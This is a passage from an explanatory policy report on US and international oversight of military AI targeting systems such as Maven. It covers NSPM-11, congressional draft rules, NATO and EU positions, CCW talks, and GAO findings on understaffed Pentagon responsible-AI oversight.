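The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, and the memorandum did not tell it to extend the directive to decision support. The memorandum does require agencies to test AI systems and train their users. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, it places accountability for AI in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. However, the clause that holds commanders responsible refers to Americans' free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, and doesn't mention how carefully anyone must review a target abroad.

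Congress may close the gap. Just Security reports that Section 1524 of the House defence bill would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called an extension to mission planning a "big change". The Senate committee's draft is more detailed. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that it would require systems to allow supervision and intervention and to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures and near misses. According to Just Security, the Senate text also requires training in how to question and override AI outputs. This requirement comes closer than the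 other proposals to what a reviewer needs.

The chambers still have to agree on one text, which Congress usually passes in December or January. A law would be harder to undo than a directive. The analyst Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise Pentagon directives without asking Congress. But neither draft sets a minimum review time or limits the number of targets per reviewer, so a headquarters could comply with either and still spend 86 seconds reviewing each target.

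NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. The principles apply to military AI generally, so they cover NATO's version of Maven. However, they are political commitments that no outside body enforces. Britain has its own standard of "appropriate human oversight".

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This is unfortunate in one respect, because the act requires high-risk civilian systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override an output. An armed force could adopt those requirements voluntarily.

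International talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have focused on autonomous weapons, and 42 states issued a joint statement there in September 2025. The organisation Article 36 urged governments to use the convention's 2026 Review Conference to move to treaty negotiations, and to address AI-led targeting separately. A treaty that covered only weapons that select their own targets would leave out a system like Maven, in which a person approves each target. Broader UN discussions of military AI, to which the ICRC sent its 2025 submission, have produced no binding rules.

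### Who checks the Pentagon's systems

Rules also need people to apply them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), citing an October finding by GAO, reports that the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten authorised posts in its responsible-AI office as of February 2026. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI across the department that month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The three staff were not supposed to supervise all of these uses, since the military services and agencies carry out the policy themselves, but those bodies depend on the office for guidance and tools.

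Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's working council for coordinating responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It also reports that officials from four parts of the department told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) they had run into problems during that period that collaboration would have helped with. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, and four said that none of their requirements matched the department's responsible-AI principles.

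Other safeguards have shrunk. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions by two-thirds, although the Senate draft would give that office more to do. Crootof writes that the department has eliminated the positions of about 166 people it had hired to reduce civilian harm. According to Just Security, the policies behind that work remain intact on paper but have drastically fewer resources.

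The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to fix the council's roles and meeting schedule and to address the staff shortage. But the Pentagon's January strategy had already changed what the office is supposed to promote. GAO notes that responsible AI now includes using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.
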